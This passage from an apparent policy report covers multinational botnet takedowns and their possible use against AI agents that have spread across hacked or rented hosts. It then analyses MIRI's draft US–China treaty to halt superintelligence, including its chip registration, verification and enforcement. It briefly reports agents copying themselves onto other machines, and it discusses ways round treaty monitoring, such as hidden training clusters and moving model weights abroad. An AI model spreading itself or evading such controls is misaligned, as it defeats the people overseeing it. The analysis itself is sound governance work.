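Repeating the operation has some advantages. Police used a customer database from the first round to find people who had paid for access to infected computers, and detained or questioned five of them. In the June 2026 round, they also removed malware from 14,971 websites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*.

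### One timetable and many separate powers

The countries in a botnet operation agree on a plan and a date, but each country's officers act under their own commanders and domestic warrants. A country that declines to join cannot stop the others, whereas under the dual key arrangement in Bosnia, either the UN or NATO could stop an air strike by withholding its agreement. However, if the country that declines leaves the servers on its territory running, they may be enough for the network to recover.

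A small group can also keep an operation secret more easily. The FBI notified authorities in more than 50 countries that companies there hosted IP addresses the Emotet gang had compromised, but fewer than ten countries took part in the operation against Emotet. Secrecy would be much harder for a shared oversight body with 100 members if every member had to approve an operation.

Private companies often see more of a network than the police do, and they own many of the machines. In June 2026, a US court authorised Microsoft to act against the malware programs StealC and Amadey at the same time as the police. Microsoft used AI to analyse the two programs and found that they relied on the same infrastructure, although different criminals had written them. This allowed its lawyers to treat them as a single conspiracy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down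 StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). Microsoft also cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers.

Private specialists who help police disrupt botnets need legal protection. Boll, Gärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr*, warn that security researchers in Germany risk prosecution because stopping an attack often requires the same techniques as carrying one out. In the Emotet case, Frankfurt prosecutors appointed private specialists as official experts in the proceedings.

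### Changing software on other people's computers

The Emotet file altered computers without their owners' consent and mostly without their knowledge. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the courts should review its actions. BornCity asked whether removing the malware might itself count as computer sabotage under German law. The US Justice Department stressed that foreign officers, not the FBI, had replaced the malware, and that the operation touched only what the criminals had installed. But in April 2021 the FBI itself deleted malicious files from hundreds of mail servers without the owners' consent.

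Few owners would want to keep the malware, and an infected computer can harm other people, so a narrow removal under a court order seems justified. The objection is stronger when the computer is abroad. A German judge can decide what the BKA may do under German law, but neither an owner in Brazil nor Brazil's government has a say in that decision. Germany would surely object if Chinese police sent files to German computers under a Chinese court order.

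France tried a more cautious approach in 2024 against PlugX, a worm that had spread to more than 170 countries. The French security company Sekoia could send infected machines a command to remove the worm, but because of the legal risk it left the decision to each country. Security Affairs calls this a "sovereign disinfection process". Sekoia built a website where national authorities could select networks in their own country and start the clean-up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The Hacker News (2024) reports that a legal framework was in place for ten countries and that the campaign reached 5,539 internet addresses. In the United States, courts authorised removal from about 4,258 computers and networks, CyberScoop reported. Leaving the decision to each country respects its authority, but machines stay infected where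 the government does nothing.

Germany may soon have clearer rules under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill the government sent to parliament in June. Federal police could forbid someone to operate a dangerous system, redirect its traffic, and delete or change harmful data on it without the owner's knowledge. They would need a court order if a measure gave them access to data on a private system. In an emergency, senior officials could issue the order themselves, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. The BKA would need 264 more staff. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving new powers to several agencies without binding rules on how they should coordinate.

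### Stopping AI agents on many hosts

No police force is publicly known to have tried this method on AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference from the botnet cases. The method best suits agents that have spread to rented or hacked machines in several countries, as some did on a small scale in July 2026. The states that host those machines could agree on a time, and each could order its own cloud companies to switch the machines off then. Consent would often be easier to get than it was with Emotet, because a cloud company owns its computers and can usually end a customer's contract for misuse.

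How many machines the police must reach depends on where the model is running. If agents on hacked computers send their requests to a model in one data centre, shutting down that model disables all of them. Emotet's operators similarly lost the use of infected computers once the police held the servers. If each group of agents has its own copy of the weights, there may be no central point to attack. Police had a similar problem with the Sality botnet, whose infected machines communicate directly with each other. Europol had supported work against it since 2017, but US-led authorities did not cut off its operator until 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Copies of a frontier model would be easier to look for than infected home computers, because they need powerful chips that relatively few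 hosts have.

Missing a few copies of a model's weights would matter more than missing a few Emotet servers, because one copy is enough to start again. If the police had a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would find all the copies about 60% of the time if there were 50, and about 13% of the time if there were 200. The states should therefore plan for several rounds from the start, as Endgame's members do, and keep watching the hosts between rounds.

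Speed is a bigger difficulty. The German investigation of Emotet took almost two and a half years, while agents could move to new machines within hours. States would have to do most of the legal work in advance, with standard requests for assistance approved by each country's lawyers. The German hybrid order is a useful model because it covered servers that investigators had not yet found. If a judge had to approve each new address separately, the agents could easily move again before the police acted.

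The German bill may also leave a gap where nobody intended an attack, because it defines the danger by reference to hacking offences, which require intent under German law. A court might have to decide whether the police can use the new powers against agents that broke into a system on their own initiative. It would be simpler to let the police act whenever a system is breaking into others, and to leave the question of guilt for later.

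Police operations like these would not stop a developer whose own government protects it, since European police could remove copies of an American or Chinese model only from servers in Europe. Emotet's core group was probably protected only by a government that declined to arrest them, and that was enough for the botnet to return.

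## A drafted US–China agreement to halt the development of superintelligence

Halting frontier AI everywhere would take an agreement between the United States and China. The most detailed draft, which has no official standing, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a 16-page conference version under the same title in July 2026. The agreement would put most high-end AI chips under inspection, ban large training runs and let members use force against anyone who continued them.

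### What the draft would ban, and why

Scher and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty defines it more narrowly, as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge how intelligent a model is or what its developer intended.

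The case for a halt rests on the state of alignment research. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from its weights or correct them by hand. Scher and colleagues expect developers to build superintelligence before they know how to control it, and think human extinction would plausibly follow. Their argument would hold even if the risk were smaller. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station.

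Amodei has given similar odds, 10 to 25%, that something goes catastrophically wrong, yet he opposes a general pause. The two sides disagree mainly about whether testing can reveal a dangerous model in time. Amodei thinks it can, so he proposes that developers slow down and check each step. MIRI's team thinks developers can't rely on testing and have to stop well before models become dangerous, though nobody knows when that will be. The team would keep the halt in place for decades if necessary.

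The draft sets these compute thresholds:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval, must accept monitoring and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars or medicine.
- For a model that existed before the treaty, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP.

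The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. Those models could stay in use, partly because nobody can recall published weights. New general-purpose models would have to be trained with less compute than many that people already use. The low limit leaves a margin in case training methods keep improving.

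### Who decides and who can block

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the chip registers, write the technical rules and coordinate inspections. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's director-general to a four-year term and could dismiss them.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can block it |
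|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | Either state |
| Pause a monitored run | The Technical Body | Either state, by veto |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | The director-general | Either state; the change lapses after 30 days unless both approve it |
| Inspect a suspected site | The Council | Either state |
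| Find that a member broke the treaty | The Council | Either state |
| Sabotage or attack a site | Any member with credible evidence | Nobody in advance; the Council reviews the action |
| Amend the treaty | The Council | Either state; other members can only make recommendations |

This is a dual-key arrangement, as in Bosnia. Requiring both states to approve a training run lets either one block it, which suits a treaty against training. But if both must approve an inspection, a state under suspicion can block its own inspection.

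Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each government learn a great deal without the other's vote. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and each also runs its own verification through its intelligence services. Each would still need a joint verdict to act through the treaty.

The two states on the Council would also pay the whole regular budget, and the draft provides no reserve in case one pays late.

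### Registering chips and restricting research

The draft requires any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a registered and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a restricted model. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small unregistered cluster could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would struggle to train a banned one.

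By the same calculation, a developer with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and one with 100,000 would reach it in less than three hours.

States have 120 days to register every covered cluster, with its location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. They must update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Companies can keep their chips and leave large data centres where they are, but owners of small clusters may have to move their hardware to a shared facility and use it remotely. The implementation plan is slower than the treaty's deadline. It starts monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by day 10, but expects to reach the smallest covered clusters only in the second year.

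The Technical Body would also monitor chip factories, and could shut down production where it could not track the output.

Limits on training runs would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computation, so the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each topic as controlled, which allows research under monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need a national agency to punish violations.

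This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. It would also face a legal challenge in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate free speech.

### What inspectors could detect

Verifiers would have to establish how the registered chips are being used and whether anyone has unregistered ones. The table draws on the draft and on an earlier survey of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

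| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips | Usable now, if suppliers cooperate |
| Satellite pictures and electricity data | Data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s | Small clusters | Usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether registered chips are still there | What the chips compute | Usable now, if the state grants access |
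| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing directly; they make a large run across many groups inefficient | Training that needs little communication | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | False records of what chips computed | Work on unregistered chips | Needs a computing centre that both states trust |
| Controls in or attached to the chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Tampering by a skilled state | Two to five years for secure versions |
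| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, with legal protection |

Slowing the connections works because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions need to send only text. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* identifies a possible workaround. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, most of the computing goes into the practice. A developer could run the practice on monitored chips and calculate the updates on a small hidden cluster.

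Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of development. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. But *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still describes verification as "an orphaned problem".

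AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for verification technology. Each could send inspectors into the other's AI companies to visit their buildings and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could then check rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems run research by themselves. These inspections would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that AI companies leak so badly that a determined state can already steal most of what it wants.

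That reply is weak, because an inspector with a login could read nearly everything, while a thief gets only some of the files and may be caught. In late 2026 OpenAI did not even let friendly American evaluators read its internal chat. But the larger point that physical access can often replace missing technology still holds, and Scher and Thiergart make it too. If both governments were frightened enough to want a halt, they might well accept the loss of secrets, especially if they had agreed to stop building on them.

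Hidden sites would remain a problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Inspectors inside the known companies would not see those chips unless somebody told them where to look.

### A suspected training run, from first sign to halt

Suppose inspectors are working at a registered data centre in a member state that is not on the Council. A technician tells them that an unregistered hall nearby holds 10,000 H100s and began a training run that morning. The run would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 28 hours.

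| Stage | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A confidential channel to the Technical Body, and protection for the technician | How many inspectors there are, who employs them, who is on duty, and how fast they must pass the warning on |
| Questions | The state must acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain within five days | Whether it must stop the run and preserve its records meanwhile |
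| Decision to inspect | A member can skip the questions and ask the Council for an inspection; the United States and China must both agree | How long they may take, and who decides for each of them |
| Access | The state must open the hall within 24 hours; until then, others may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it | Who leads the team, and who cuts the data lines |
| Halt | A state that discovers a banned run must halt and report it | Which official gives the order, by when, and whether inspectors may switch off the machines if nobody else does |
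| Afterwards | The Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and can call for sanctions | What happens to saved copies of the model |

Even if both governments approved the inspection at once, the inspected state would not have to open the hall for another 24 hours, and the run would be almost over by then. If the complaining member first waited five days for an explanation, the developer could finish the run about five times before inspectors entered. Scher and colleagues based the five-day limit on the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they accept that five may still be too long.

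The inspection could take longer to start because both the inspected state and the member that requested it must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body's lists of approved people would help, but the draft sets no deadline for choosing from them. Searching vehicles also wouldn't stop anyone from sending the weights abroad by cable.

Some of these gaps are deliberate, since Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that governments would negotiate. The annexes could set staff numbers, but a duty to stop an activity before disputing whether it must stop would change what states had agreed to, so it belongs in the treaty itself.

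The draft is much stronger at registered sites than at unregistered ones. If the Technical Body cannot tell whether chips are doing banned work, the chips must stay off until it can, so inspectors would not have to prove a violation. The draft also allows for chips that the Council can disable remotely, but unregistered sites would be the least likely to have them.

If the hall were in China or the United States, the treaty's procedure could stop at the third stage, because the suspected state could withhold its vote for an inspection and, later, for a finding that it had broken the treaty. Its rival would probably treat the refusal as an admission of guilt, but could then use only the treaty powers that it can exercise alone.

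### Violators and states outside the treaty

Article XII lets a member sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or destroy them in a military strike, and calls these Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, the member should normally use them only after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council have failed. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. If the Council later finds the action unjustified, it can impose penalties, though a Council member that had launched the attack could block that finding.

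Scher and colleagues base the case for a strike against a training run on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Lawyers disagree about whether states may strike first against a threat that is still developing. Members could agree not to object to a strike, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise and could treat it as an act of war.

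A chip shortage would matter more to most non-members than the threat of bombing. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the main processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, whose existing chips would wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries and prosecute researchers who moved there to continue banned work. States that joined would get access to members' computing centres, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

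A ban on chip sales should work against a country that starts with few chips, but smuggling would weaken it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities broke it up. At the draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days. The ban would therefore need to be paired with tracking of individual chips.

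A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Few small states could resist pressure to comply, but nobody could force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

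### Three other designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. It would bind states, whose own regulators would supervise developers and stop training runs that broke the rules. The agency would set standards, check that national regulators applied them, and share the benefits of AI. A second treaty would bar countries without a certified regulator from importing the most advanced chips, which would leave enforcement to the states that export them. This would put heavy pressure on most countries but little on the United States, whose companies design the chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as it learns to make its own.

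A treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would set a compute threshold above which developers in member states must pass audits. The audits would cover the model, its protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if the risks proved unacceptable. Developers could keep building larger models as long as they passed the audits, which would make the treaty much easier for governments to sign than a ban.

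Its weak point is that auditors would have to recognise the danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues object that tests for dangerous abilities can't reveal risks nobody has thought of, so they prefer a fixed limit on computation. The institutes would also need legal powers that most lack today. The British institute could not even keep its access to American models through September 2026.

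Belfield's other proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out frontier training runs together at heavily guarded sites. It would bind only the partners, whose governments could halt a run because they would control the sites. The United States could start the project without China's agreement, which Belfield leaves to the last of five phases. He expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. China would probably see it as an alliance to win the race and would have strong reason to speed up its own work. The project would therefore settle who is in command within one bloc, but it would probably make a US–China agreement harder to reach.

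### Objections and replies

The first obstacle is that neither government wants the treaty, as Scher and colleagues admit. MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The two governments would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that the governments discussed in autumn 2026 would belong to the second step.

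Even that may be fragile. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged the two governments to use their September summit to gain time for AI safety, but the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI talks as a formal result of an earlier summit in May, while Washington issued no matching statement. Still, tracking chips and testing verification methods would be useful under almost any later agreement, so governments could begin both even if they doubt this treaty.

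Better algorithms are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could secretly match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP by using only 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in a week. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, this would be possible in about two and a half years.

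The draft responds with the research ban and with thresholds that the director-general can lower overnight. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that when a model matches an earlier one's test results with less computation, regulators lower the threshold by a corresponding amount. That would work for gradual progress that inspectors can see, but not for a secret breakthrough. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would also eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection.

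Existing models may be an even bigger weakness. The draft allows them to keep running because, in August 2025, its authors did not think these models could do much to advance AI research. If AI systems are now helping to build their successors faster, as Amodei says, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a training run. A version for 2027 would need rules on this from the start.

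Critics can also object that a treaty permitting air strikes might cause the war it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that frightened states would attack anyway, and that written conditions make mistakes and abuse less likely. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the treaty's members to former enemies who form a defensive alliance against a common threat. The comparison works best when the target is a small state that both powers want to stop. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, even if the attacker had published its reasons. The attacker would also be judging its own evidence, as the United States and Britain did before invading Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

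Other governments may dislike giving Washington and Beijing so much power, since they would have to open their data centres and obey amendments they could not vote on. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can act quickly, and that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to the race, but it does not justify excluding other states from decisions for decades. Admitting more states to the Council would also give each of them a veto over inspections. It would be better to let a majority of members order inspections, including in the US and China, though neither country is likely to accept that soon.

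Finally, a halt would deprive the world of whatever larger models might have achieved. The draft keeps existing services running and encourages specialised AI for medicine and science, so people would lose mostly future benefits. Those losses would fall unevenly. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, nine of which had no AI chips in those regions. Many poorer countries depend on models that others publish, and he warns that cutting off access without offering an alternative drives people to unmonitored systems. He is writing about limits on published models, but the same could happen under a halt. MIRI's offer of shared computing centres would help if the treaty guaranteed it, but the current draft only expresses a wish to preserve access to AI's benefits.
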